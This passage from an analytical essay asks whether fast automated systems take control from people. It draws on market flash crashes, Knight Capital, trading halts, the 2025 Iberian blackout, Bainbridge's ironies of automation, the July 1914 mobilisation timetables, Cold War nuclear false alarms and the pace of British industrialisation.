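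If replacing human traders with machines had caused these events, the pattern should have changed as the replacement happened. The comparison is not decisive, because high-frequency firms already did much of the trading in 2007. Henrichs and colleagues also lacked complete order records and do not rule out other causes. Still, the explanation based on missing orders needs fewer assumptions than one based on the market entering a new phase, and the researchers observed the widening gap directly.

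They also found that the price usually stayed near its new level for the first few trades after an event. Within the next 50 to 100 trades, it became clear whether the price would recover almost fully or only partly. People therefore can't count on a quick rebound like the one in the Flash Crash.

The size of the harm matters more to the question of control than its cause. Nobody can step in during a crash that lasts 25 milliseconds, whether a machine's strategy or a missing order produced it. But a fall of 0.8% is 40 cents on a $50 share. Thousands of these events have happened without most investors noticing, and on this evidence they seldom spread. They show that machines can act too fast for people to intervene, but they do little to show that people lose anything important as a result.

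Regulators have sometimes allowed exchanges to slow trading deliberately. In 2016 they let a new exchange, IEX, delay orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre. The delay was meant to reduce the advantage of the fastest traders. It was too short for people to intervene, since a person needs nearly 3,000 times as long. Johnson (2017), in *To slow, or not to slow?*, pointed out that nobody knew how the delay would affect the market as a whole. In his example, late price reports arrived in bunches, each a few milliseconds before a sudden change in a share's price. He thinks that trading programs mistook each bunch for a burst of activity. Delaying one part of a fast system can make matters worse because the other parts then act on old information.

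### Knight Capital and the trading halts

An automated system can also ruin a firm before its operators can stop it. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. A technician had installed new software on only seven of the firm's eight servers. On the eighth, customers' orders triggered an obsolete program that kept sending orders to the market after it should have stopped. The firm needed a $400 million rescue within days.

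Forty-five minutes is a long time by the standards of the Flash Crash, and Knight's staff did react. According to the SEC's October 2013 order against the firm, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the obsolete program run on those as well. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, the staff could stop the machine but didn't know what was wrong with it. The faster it traded, the more the firm lost for each minute they spent finding out.

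A limit set in advance would have greatly reduced Knight's losses. In November 2010 the SEC had adopted a rule requiring firms with direct access to the exchanges to have automatic checks that block orders beyond preset financial limits, and it found that Knight's checks were inadequate. The failure was therefore partly one of compliance, and other firms could avoid it without slowing their trading.

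Regulators have also set limits for the market as a whole. Rules for halting all share trading after a very large fall already existed in 2010, but the Flash Crash did not trigger them. That June the SEC approved a trial that paused trading in any S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes, and in September it extended the trial to about 1,000 large companies and some funds. From 2013 a stricter system replaced the trial. It prevents trades outside a band around a share's recent average price and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. Trading in all shares now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. Falls of 7% halted trading four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, and the market reopened each time.

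These halts have not ended sudden price moves. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a sharp swing in the price of US government bonds on 15 October 2014, and in a summary of their work for the LSE's business blog they call for mechanisms that stop such crashes before they occur. Halts can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, American shares and funds were halted nearly 1,300 times, and traders struggled to price funds when some of the shares they held were not trading.

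At the start of 2016, China's regulators introduced a rule that halted the stock market for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed it for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on the first trading day of the year and again three days later, when it had been open for less than half an hour. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the halt could trap them. The regulators suspended the rule that same week.

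The Chinese rule failed, but the people in charge kept control of it. They decided its effect was harmful and removed the rule within days. Machines or panicking investors may move too fast for anyone to direct, but the rules that govern them change slowly enough for people to manage.

### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

Electricity grids are a harder test because operators cannot pause them. Generators have to match demand from moment to moment, and a total shutdown is the failure that operators are trying to avoid.

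On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity at 12:33 p.m., after a collapse that took about 90 seconds. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, published the final report in March 2026. The report, by a 49-member expert panel, attributes the blackout to many interacting causes, including grid oscillations, gaps in voltage control and sudden cuts in the output of Spanish generators. It describes the blackout as the first of its kind.

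A grid's voltage has to stay within a band. If it rises too high it can damage equipment, so power stations, wind farms and solar plants have devices that automatically disconnect them. In Spain many generators were also helping to hold the voltage down, so each one that disconnected raised the voltage a little further and caused more to disconnect. Over those 90 seconds the Spanish grid was unstable, like the upright stick.

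As with the trading firms' separate pauses in 2010, each owner had a good reason to protect its own equipment, but together these devices brought down the system. A fixed rule can work as intended on every machine and still do harm if its designers considered each machine only in isolation.

The grid operators could have lowered the voltage with shunt reactors, which are large coils that reduce voltage when connected to the grid. But staff in Spain connected them by hand, and did so too late. In the half hour before the collapse, the operators had also dealt with two bouts of oscillation, using measures that calmed the oscillations but tended to raise the voltage. People were thus in control at 12:20 and made reasonable decisions, but some of those decisions left them less margin at 12:32.

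The automatic protection on the power lines between Spain and France worked well. It cut the lines within seconds as the Spanish grid fell out of step with the rest of Europe's, and the blackout stopped near the border, apart from a brief loss of power in a small part of France. Engineers had decided years earlier, without the pressure of an emergency, when the lines should be cut. Nobody could have made that decision by hand in time, and a person might have hesitated to cut off a neighbour that needed help.

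People then restored the supply in stages, using power from France and Morocco and from stations that can start without outside electricity. Portugal had its grid back shortly after midnight and Spain by about four in the morning, nearly 16 hours after a loss of control that had lasted a minute and a half.

The panel recommended more automation, so that voltage control depends less on someone connecting a coil in time, along with better monitoring and closer exchange of data between the companies involved. According to ENTSO-E, the technology for these solutions already exists. The panel also wanted regulation to adapt to the changing power system. Spain had added a great deal of wind and solar power, but its rules still did not require most of those plants to adjust to changes in voltage as conventional power stations did. Part of the response lag was therefore years long, which gave regulators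 plenty of time to change the rules. A slower collapse on the day would not have shown them any sooner that they needed to.

The technology outages of November 2026 are weaker evidence about speed, because the companies have published little about most of the causes. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists failures within a week at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Federal Aviation Administration, where a network fault stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. The US government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Microsoft traced its outage to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer. Only the NSA's outage has a reported connection with haste. The director of national intelligence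 blamed it on urgent repairs to a flaw that AI had helped to find in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. In that case the danger came from people hurrying to keep up with the discovery of flaws, not from a machine acting too quickly for them.

### Delegating the fast correction

In all of these cases people lost control for seconds, minutes or hours and then regained it. Where the loss stayed small, it was usually because someone had set a limit in advance, such as the exchange's five-second pause or the devices that cut Spain off from France. On this evidence, high operating speed does not by itself end human control, but it shifts that control to an earlier time, when people choose the rules.

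Wiener objected that such rules protect only against dangers somebody has thought of. The exchange's safeguard partly overcomes this objection. Its designers were worried about chains of automatic sell orders, but it also worked in a crash that began with a fund's badly chosen program, because it responded to the price movement rather than the cause. The devices on the French border likewise needed no information about why the Spanish grid was failing. A limit on an outcome can protect against causes nobody foresaw, if people can measure the outcome and agree on how much is too much. They can do both for prices and voltages, but not for many of a technology's effects on society.

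Handing the fast correction to a machine still raises the question of what people give up. The classic treatment is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied the operators of industrial plants. She observed that engineers automate a task because they think people are unreliable at it, but leave people to do whatever the engineers could not work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

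Bainbridge thought that people are badly suited both to monitoring an automatic system and to taking over from it. Even a motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on the display. If the machine makes too many decisions for a person to follow, or makes them too quickly, the person can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Taking over is harder still. Skills fade without practice, and someone who has not been running the plant does not know what state it is in. The automatic system may also have been compensating for a growing fault, hiding it until it is too large to correct.

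The failures in trading fit this description well. The firms that went back to manual trading in 2010 could handle only some of their usual shares, and as computers take over more of the trading, fewer people have the practice to do even that. At Knight, the staff had to diagnose a program during an emergency, years after the firm had stopped using it. The Spanish case fits less well because people were doing the fast task themselves. They were too slow, and the automatic alternative would probably have been better.

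Bainbridge's paradox shows that delegating a fast task leaves people less able to cope when the automation fails, but not that they should keep the task themselves. Whether they have more control overall depends on what they do with the time they save. An exchange can use it to govern the market by reviewing every trading halt and adjusting its limits. A firm that leaves old code on its servers and ignores the warnings has given up control of the task. Bainbridge thought the most successful automatic systems might need the most spending on operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

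Delegation also tends to be hard to reverse. Once the exchanges relied on machines that trade in microseconds, no one could go back to correcting prices by hand, and each exchange now has to trust an automatic safeguard to restrain other automatic systems. People can still change the safeguard's settings, as the Chinese regulators did with theirs, but they usually learn that a setting is wrong only after it has failed. This is tolerable as long as they can recover from the failures, as they did when markets reopened after every halt and power returned in Spain.

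Bainbridge argued that if a fault needs a response within seconds, engineers must provide a reliable automatic one, whatever it costs. If they cannot, and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she argued that the plant should not be built. Her advice assumes that people can choose not to build the system, which is much harder for a government that relies on automated warning of a nuclear attack.

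## Shrinking time for decisions in war

A government loses control of a crisis if events overtake it before it can choose between outcomes. The two examples most often cited are the outbreak of the First World War, when railway timetables supposedly left Europe's leaders no time to make peace, and the warning of a nuclear attack, which gives a president only minutes to respond. A war or a near miss supports the speed argument only if leaders ran short of time. They may have had enough time but known too little, or they may have understood the danger and decided to run the risk.

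### Mobilisation by railway

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia, sent it an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war on 28 July. Russia supported Serbia, France was Russia's ally, and Germany supported Austria-Hungary. By 4 August these five countries and Britain were at war.

Before a European army of the time could fight, its government had to call up reservists, and trains had to carry them to the frontier with their horses, guns and food. Staff officers spent years planning the train schedules, because a line could carry only a limited number of trains a day and one late train held up those behind it.

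Germany expected to fight France and Russia together. Under what historians call the Schlieffen Plan, most of the German army would go west through Belgium and defeat France before Russia was ready. This could work only if Germany mobilised faster than Russia, and Russia was building railways that would speed up its mobilisation. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, German intelligence estimated in 1906 that Russia would need 30 days to mobilise. The Russian general staff put the figure at 16 to 18 days in 1911 and 13 to 15 in 1913, although troops from the Caucasus and Central Asia would still take 40. Germany needed 12 days. If that had not changed since 1906, Germany's lead over the main Russian forces had shrunk from 18 days to between one and three. If Russia prepared for a day or two without Germany noticing, most of that lead could be lost.

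The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Timetable* (1969) that these schedules forced statesmen into a war they had not intended. Barbara Tuchman had similarly written that heads of state tried to back away, "but the pull of military schedules dragged them forward". The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, seemed to confirm this at the time when he told the Prussian ministers on 30 July that "we have lost control and the landslide has begun" (translated in Jarausch 2012, *The illusion of limited war*).

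An episode two days later also fits Taylor's account. The Kaiser briefly believed that Britain would keep France out of the war and wanted to send the whole army east against Russia. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of so many men. A general from the army's railway section later argued that the trains could have been ready to go east. The British offer turned out to be a misunderstanding, so no one tested either claim.

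### What the leaders knew

Bethmann had helped to start the landslide by supporting an Austrian attack on Serbia in early July, a policy Jarausch describes as a calculated risk. Bethmann expected the attack to lead to a local, continental or world war. A local war might split Russia from France and Britain, and his generals thought they had a good chance of winning a continental one. Only a world war, with Britain on the other side, seemed unacceptable to him. He knew it could happen, and called the policy "a leap in the dark".

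Bethmann also expected mobilisation to limit his own choices. On 23 July, a week before he spoke of the landslide, he predicted that a war would begin with a hasty Russian mobilisation. Germany could then hardly keep negotiating, he said, because it would have to strike at once to have any chance of winning. Much of this evidence comes from the diary of his assistant, Kurt Riezler, and some historians suspect that Riezler rewrote the July entries later. If the diary is reliable, Bethmann foresaw this situation and still continued on the course that led to it.

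His plan depended on Austria-Hungary punishing Serbia before the rest of Europe could intervene. Instead, ministers in Vienna argued about how to do it and waited for the Hungarian harvest. Riezler complained that the Austrians seemed "to need an eternity to mobilize". He and his colleagues thought that a faster ally would have won them a diplomatic victory without a general war. They may have been wrong, but for most of July the Germans worried that Austria-Hungary was moving too slowly.

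Marc Trachtenberg concluded in a 1990–91 article that the leaders of 1914 largely understood that mobilisation meant war. In *New Light on 1914?*, a debate on the origins of the war (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), he laid more stress on what Russia did before it mobilised. At meetings on 24 and 25 July, before Austria-Hungary had declared war, the Russian government decided on extensive military preparations. Russian officials had drawn up rules for such preparations by May 1912, and Tsar Nicholas II signed them into force in March 1913. The ministers for war, the navy and foreign affairs first had to agree that war was inevitable, and then the cabinet and the tsar had to approve. Trachtenberg reasons that because the Russians tried to keep the preparations secret, they must have known that these might provoke Germany.

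German officers found out, and on 28 July Moltke warned that Germany's military position was getting worse "from day to day". Germany was therefore under real time pressure by then, but the pressure came from a risk that Russian ministers had chosen to take.

Trachtenberg considers it "largely correct" that Russia's general mobilisation on 30 July cut short a political process that would normally have led to an agreement. Bethmann had learned on 29 July that Russia had ordered a partial mobilisation, and at three the next morning he demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated settlement. On 31 July the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, was ready to go further than before and offer that Britain would have nothing more to do with the consequences if Germany made a reasonable proposal and France and Russia refused it. But news of the general mobilisation had probably reached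 Berlin before Grey drafted the telegram making this offer.

He makes a point that weakens Taylor's thesis. Governments began negotiating so late because war did not look likely until armies were preparing for it. Bethmann, for example, had assumed that Russia was bluffing until it began to mobilise. Without the military haste, war might have been avoided, but governments might also never have negotiated seriously.

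The political scientist Dale Copeland and the historian Stephen Schuker think that Trachtenberg is too generous to Germany. Copeland argues that its leaders preferred a continental war to a local one, because this was perhaps their last chance to fight before Russia became too strong. If so, Germany could have used another week of diplomacy to look for a pretext. Whether the timetables mattered therefore depends heavily on whether the German government would have accepted a peaceful settlement.

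### How far the timetables bound them

*War by timetable?* (Stevenson, 1999) looks beyond the railway schedules of July 1914 to the railway race of the preceding years, which also affected the crisis. Bethmann feared that Germany's position would become "untenable" once Russia completed its strategic lines in Poland. This was a reason to risk war in 1914 rather than face a stronger Russia in 1917, and leaders had years to consider it. Rapid change can thus make a government reckless even when it has time to think, because it expects to be weaker later.

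The value of a few days also depended on what generals believed about war. Van Evera (1984) points out that machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a large advantage, but Europeans increasingly believed that attackers had it. A German army that planned to defend its frontiers would have lost much less by letting Russia mobilise first. Railways set the speed of mobilisation, but the mistaken belief that attackers had the advantage made a day's delay seem fatal.

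Leaders delayed military steps when they had a political reason to, which they could not have done if they had been bound by mobilisation timetables. Bethmann held back German mobilisation until Russia had mobilised, so that German socialists and the British would see Russia as the aggressor. The French president, Raymond Poincaré, kept his troops ten kilometres behind the border for a similar purpose, according to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*.

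People could also change the plans once they were under way, though sometimes with terrible losses. In *War Planning*, Hamilton describes anxious and badly informed people changing them at the last minute. Austria-Hungary broke off its invasion of Serbia after frantic German appeals and moved its armies to face Russia, where it lost a third of its forces. Hamilton attributes the war itself to small groups of leaders who assessed the threats and chose to fight.

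Historians still dispute who bears the most responsibility for the war, and Robert Jervis, who introduced the 2017 debate, doubts that any consensus will last. They disagree much less about the timetables, which Trachtenberg, his critics and Hamilton all give less weight than the leaders' decisions. Almost five weeks passed between the assassination and Germany's declaration of war on Russia, and mobilisation moved faster than diplomacy only in about the last two days. This gives the speed argument some support, but the leaders reached those two days by taking risks they had had time to consider and by misjudging one another's intentions.

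### The telegraph

Diplomats of the period had already complained about the speed of the telegraph. Steury (2004) reviews *Under the Wire*, the historian David Nickles's book on the telegraph's effect on diplomacy. The telegraph cut the time a message took from weeks or months to less than a day. Crises moved faster, and public opinion, which had usually formed after a crisis was over, began to influence decisions. Some diplomats missed the old delays, which had given governments time to explore alternatives and calm down.

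Ambassadors, who had once made many decisions themselves, now had to wait for instructions and answer requests for reports. Foreign ministries gained control, because a minister who heard of a dispute the same day could restrain an ambassador before he committed the country to anything. Crises moved faster, but officials, at least those in the capital, could also respond sooner.

The telegraph was also slower in practice than the speed of electricity suggests, and it was expensive. Staff had to encode each message and send it one letter or number at a time. In 1866 the US secretary of state, William Seward, sent his first enciphered telegram to France over the Atlantic cable, and it cost three times his annual salary. On 13 July 1914 an American vice-consul in Budapest, under orders to save money, sent his warnings of war by post. They reached Washington on 27 July, a day before Austria-Hungary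 declared war.

Steury, a historian at the CIA, concludes that speed "certainly was not the issue" in July 1914, since Vienna took more than three weeks to issue its ultimatum. This is convincing for those weeks but less so for the last days of July. Even then, some of the harm came from messages that were too slow. On 29 July Bethmann appalled the Foreign Office with a clumsy offer in return for British neutrality. The German foreign minister admitted the next morning that Bethmann would not have made the offer if a warning from London had arrived a few hours earlier.

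### Minutes to answer a nuclear warning

The shortage of time is much harder to dispute with nuclear missiles. A missile launched from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater. One fired from a submarine near the coast could have arrived much sooner. The American figures in this table come from the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, and the Soviet ones from The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*.

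| Warning system | Attack | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| US radars of the early 1960s | Land-based missiles | About 15 minutes |
| US satellites of the 1970s | Land-based missiles | 25 to 30 minutes |
| US coastal radars of the late 1960s | Missiles from nearby submarines | 3 to 7 minutes |
| Soviet radars and satellites of the early 1980s | US nuclear attack | 15 to 30 minutes |

A president would have had only part of this time to decide, because officers first had to check the warning and reach the president, and then pass on any order before the missiles landed. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, recalled that President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, put the time for deciding on retaliation at three to seven minutes.

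Technology had lengthened warning times as well as shortened them. Satellites detect a missile's hot exhaust soon after launch, whereas radars detect the missile only once it comes into view, so satellites added at least ten minutes of warning. They added less for missiles launched from submarines close to the coast.

American officers handled a warning in steps. NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watched for missiles, shared its data with the Pentagon and with the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Duty officers first examined the data in a call known as a "missile display conference". If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, more senior officers joined a "threat assessment conference". The president would join only at the third step, a "missile attack conference". Hart and Goldwater counted 147 display conferences about possible threats to North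 America between January 1979 and June 1980, roughly two a week. They listed four threat assessment conferences and found that nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

The earliest of the four began before dawn on 3 October 1979. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), a memo to Brzezinski from his military assistant, describes the warning call. A West Coast radar had indicated with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. As Odom listened, he wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". No second radar confirmed the track, and no impact occurred at the predicted time. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

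On 9 November the screens showed an attack by 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Missile crews went on high alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft and ten fighters took off. The aircraft from which the president was supposed to command a nuclear war also took off, without the president on board. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), it took six minutes to find that satellite data did not confirm an attack. Radar sites detected nothing either.

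The "attack" was a test scenario that had entered the live warning display. Investigators spent months on the failure without establishing how this happened. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". American officials drafted a reply calling his message "inaccurate and unacceptable".

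Real missiles prompted the next threat assessment conference, in March 1980. Soviet forces had launched four from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the area where one might land appeared to include Alaska and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) recorded in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the call ended after five minutes, when the missiles came down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

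The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, describes how a computer generated false missile warnings. On 28 May false figures appeared for six seconds. On 3 June, at about 2:26 a.m., the Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles and soon afterwards 200. Within two minutes the command had ordered crews to their aircraft to start the engines. After six minutes its display showed 2,020 missiles. After 12 minutes the Pentagon's display showed 200, and a little later 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly all landed already.

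The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. NORAD confirmed there was no attack. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, slightly longer than a real missile would have taken to arrive. On 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, it recurred and crews started their engines again.

Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens stayed blank because they received their data by another route, and NORAD could not see the messages it was sending.

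The best-known story of these alarms is also the least certain. Gates recalled Brzezinski saying that Odom called him at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. One minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 commentary placed the calls in November 1979, whereas Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour of that day's alarm. The story rests on memory, but if it is accurate, Carter came within a minute of being advised to retaliate against an attack that did not exist, though he would still have had to agree.

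### The alarms and the war scare of 1983

The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on the night of 26 September 1983. Its new warning satellites indicated one American missile launch and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. He later said that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust. Most of the evidence about Petrov's reasoning comes from his own recollections, so it is weaker than the evidence about the American alarms.

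The timing made it especially dangerous, because Soviet-American relations were very bad that autumn and the United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, much closer to Soviet targets than missiles in America. In November NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet forces went on alert. A secret American review in 1990 concluded that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger", as The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports.

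Able Archer lasted for days, which gave American officials time to consider how the exercise might look from Moscow, but they did not understand how frightened some Soviet leaders were. Lack of time was not the main danger in that case. Shorter warning could make such fear worse, though, because a government that expects only a few minutes' notice has more reason to act on suspicion.

### How close the alarms came to war

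The American alarms ended safely because people compared several sources of information. According to Hart and Goldwater, officers in June 1980 had reason to doubt the alarm because no satellite or radar had detected a launch, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts saw different numbers.

Two of these checks would have been much less help in November 1979, when the computer displayed a scenario designed to look like an attack. Officers could still see that the sensors had detected nothing. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* points out that low political tension also helped. But sensors can be wrong too. In October 1960 a radar in Greenland mistook the moonrise over Norway for dozens of Soviet missiles, as Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* retells. Officers needed at least one source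 that did not share the fault, and enough time to consult it.

Poor information and a lack of time are therefore hard to separate in these cases. A false warning becomes dangerous if people have to act before they can find out that it is false. In November, it took about six minutes to establish from satellite data that the warning was false, roughly as long as a president had to decide. Checking starts before anyone wakes the president, so the two periods do not begin at the same moment, but there was still little time to spare.

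Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war in June 1980. In their view, the electronic part of the system had failed and the human part had corrected it. Sending crews to their bombers was a precaution, and only senior leaders could have ordered an attack. Brown likewise assured Carter that human safeguards would prevent any irreversible action, but admitted that the repeated alarms had weakened his confidence in the computers.

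*NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, attributes the system's problems to poor management and unsuitable computers. In 1985, GAO officials testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, regards the alarms as symptoms of a badly designed organisation. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argues that officers might have launched bombers or done something worse if a Soviet missile test had coincided with one of the alarms, or if relations had been more strained. He also thinks defence officials learned too little, because they blamed a cheap chip or an individual's mistake and persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof.

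These readings differ mainly over what could have happened. Hart and Goldwater are right that several barriers still stood between the false displays and a war, but the safe outcomes are weak evidence that those barriers would hold every time. Even if each of the four alarms serious enough for a threat assessment conference had carried a one-in-five chance of disaster, far higher than either side believes, there would still have been a 41% chance that all four would end harmlessly (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The hundreds of lesser alarms add little evidence, since officers dismissed them before anyone faced a hard choice. None of the four serious alarms occurred during a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962, when officers would have been more inclined to believe the screens.

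Precautions on one side can also alarm the other. When journalists asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert with their own, starting a chain reaction, a US defence official would not rule it out, replying, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do". The crews starting their engines were like the Russian ministers of July 1914, who began preparations partly to protect themselves and so made Germany less safe. Two forces that react to each other this way can form an unstable system. Slower steps would give each side more time to learn why the other had moved.

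After the failures in share trading and electricity supply, people recovered within hours and then improved the rules, but there might be no recovery from a mistaken nuclear launch. A system that fails once in 1,000 times would therefore be frightening for a missile force, even though it would be excellent for a stock exchange. The false alarms show that if people correct an error a few minutes too late, the loss of control could be permanent, at least for the societies involved. They do not show that speed has already taken control of nuclear weapons away from people.

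### Buying time and losing it again

Governments can reduce their dependence on those few minutes. A submarine that an enemy cannot find does not have to fire before the enemy's missiles land. The United States sent its first submarine with long-range nuclear missiles on patrol in 1960, and other nuclear powers followed. British prime ministers write a letter to the captain of each missile submarine, to be kept in a safe on board, saying what to do if an attack destroys the government. A prime minister can spend days deciding what to write, although nobody can foresee the circumstances in which a captain might open the letter.

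Other measures reduce the risk of a mistaken or unauthorized attack, though they do not give leaders more time once a missile is in flight. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow sometimes took many hours, so in 1963 the two governments set up a direct line, which they could use to explain an accident. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. The locks required a code, so that an officer who panicked could not use a weapon before the president had made a decision.

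After the 1980 alarms, NORAD changed the format of its test messages, added a screen that showed what it was sending, and opened permanent voice lines between the command posts. The Strategic Air Command's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' own data, under most conditions, before alerting the bomber crews. These changes cost little and saved time by exposing errors sooner. Replacing equipment took much longer. Hart and Goldwater found that NORAD had planned its computer system in 1968 but did not bring it into use until 1979, and that such equipment was usually obsolete by the time it entered service.

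War plans can take the time away again. In the late 1970s, American planners put more emphasis on the option to launch land-based missiles during an attack, before the enemy could destroy them. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, thought this weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation that the attack was real. With submarines at sea, the United States could still retaliate after losing every land-based missile. The three-to-seven-minute limit therefore results partly from the flight time of missiles and partly from a decision to keep the option of firing before enemy missiles land. Similarly, Germany might have been able to wait days longer under a plan other than the Schlieffen Plan.

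In the 1980s Soviet engineers built Perimeter, a system close to the push-button war that worried Wiener. If nuclear explosions had occurred and contact with the leadership had been lost, a few officers in a deep bunker could send up rockets that would transmit launch orders to the missiles. Blair was uneasy that so few people controlled so much automation. Yet Perimeter may also have given leaders more time to decide, because those who believe their forces will retaliate even if they themselves are dead have less reason to fire at the first warning.

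In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the Pershing IIs. This removed some of the weapons that gave the least warning, but false alarms continued. In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase from which he could authorise a nuclear strike. The operators soon saw that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

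Much of the time governments gained is now at risk. As late as 2019, the United States and Russia kept forces they could launch within minutes, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). The 1987 treaty ended that August, after the United States accused Russia of breaking it and withdrew. In August 2025, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by its own moratorium on deploying the missiles the treaty had banned. In December, Belarus announced that it was hosting Oreshnik, a Russian missile of this class that can carry nuclear warheads. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Both countries have also developed hypersonic gliders, which ground radars detect later than ballistic warheads because they fly lower.

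Ballistic missiles fly no faster than they did in 1980. Governments have shortened warning times mainly by placing missiles closer to their targets, making them harder to detect and letting treaties lapse. They took years over those decisions and knew what the effect would be, so if a president one day has too little time to tell a false alarm from an attack, the shortage will result from risks that governments chose to take.

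## Industrialisation and the pace of social change

Between about 1760 and 1850, much of Britain's work moved from cottages and fields into mills, mines and towns. People had years to argue about these changes, whereas a president facing a nuclear warning might have only minutes to decide. The speed argument could still apply to industrialisation because it also covers the pace of change, and a society can fall behind even when no single decision is urgent.

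### How fast Britain changed

*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) compares output per worker with what workers' earnings could buy. Both series start at 100 in 1770.

| Year | Output per worker | Buying power of earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 |
| 1780 | 104 | 105 |
| 1790 | 104 | 109 |
| 1800 | 114 | 109 |
| 1810 | 119 | 110 |
| 1820 | 116 | 112 |
| 1830 | 125 | 114 |
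| 1840 | 144 | 127 |
| 1850 | 154 | 149 |
| 1860 | 164 | 155 |

Output per worker rose by only 16% in the first fifty years of industrialisation, and it fell during the 1810s. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, estimates that output per person grew by 0.44% a year in the second half of the eighteenth century and 0.74% in the first half of the nineteenth. At the higher rate, it takes about 94 years to double. Output per person had grown slightly faster in the decades after the Black Death, but only because the population was shrinking. Industrialisation was new in that population and output per person rose together, with few setbacks.

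Between 1950 and 1973 British output per person grew about three times as fast as it had in the early nineteenth century, yet few people remember those years as a time when change was out of control. An economy's overall growth rate is therefore a poor measure of whether people can keep up with change.

Industrialisation was very fast for people in a few trades and towns, but slow for most others. Broadberry estimates that industrial output grew 3% a year from 1801 to 1851, doubling roughly every 23 years. But textiles, metals and machine-making, the industries most people associate with the period, employed only 13.4% of workers even in 1851. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, yet Crafts estimates that until 1830 steam added no more than 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Steam's largest contribution came nearly a century after the patent.

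### How quickly inventions spread

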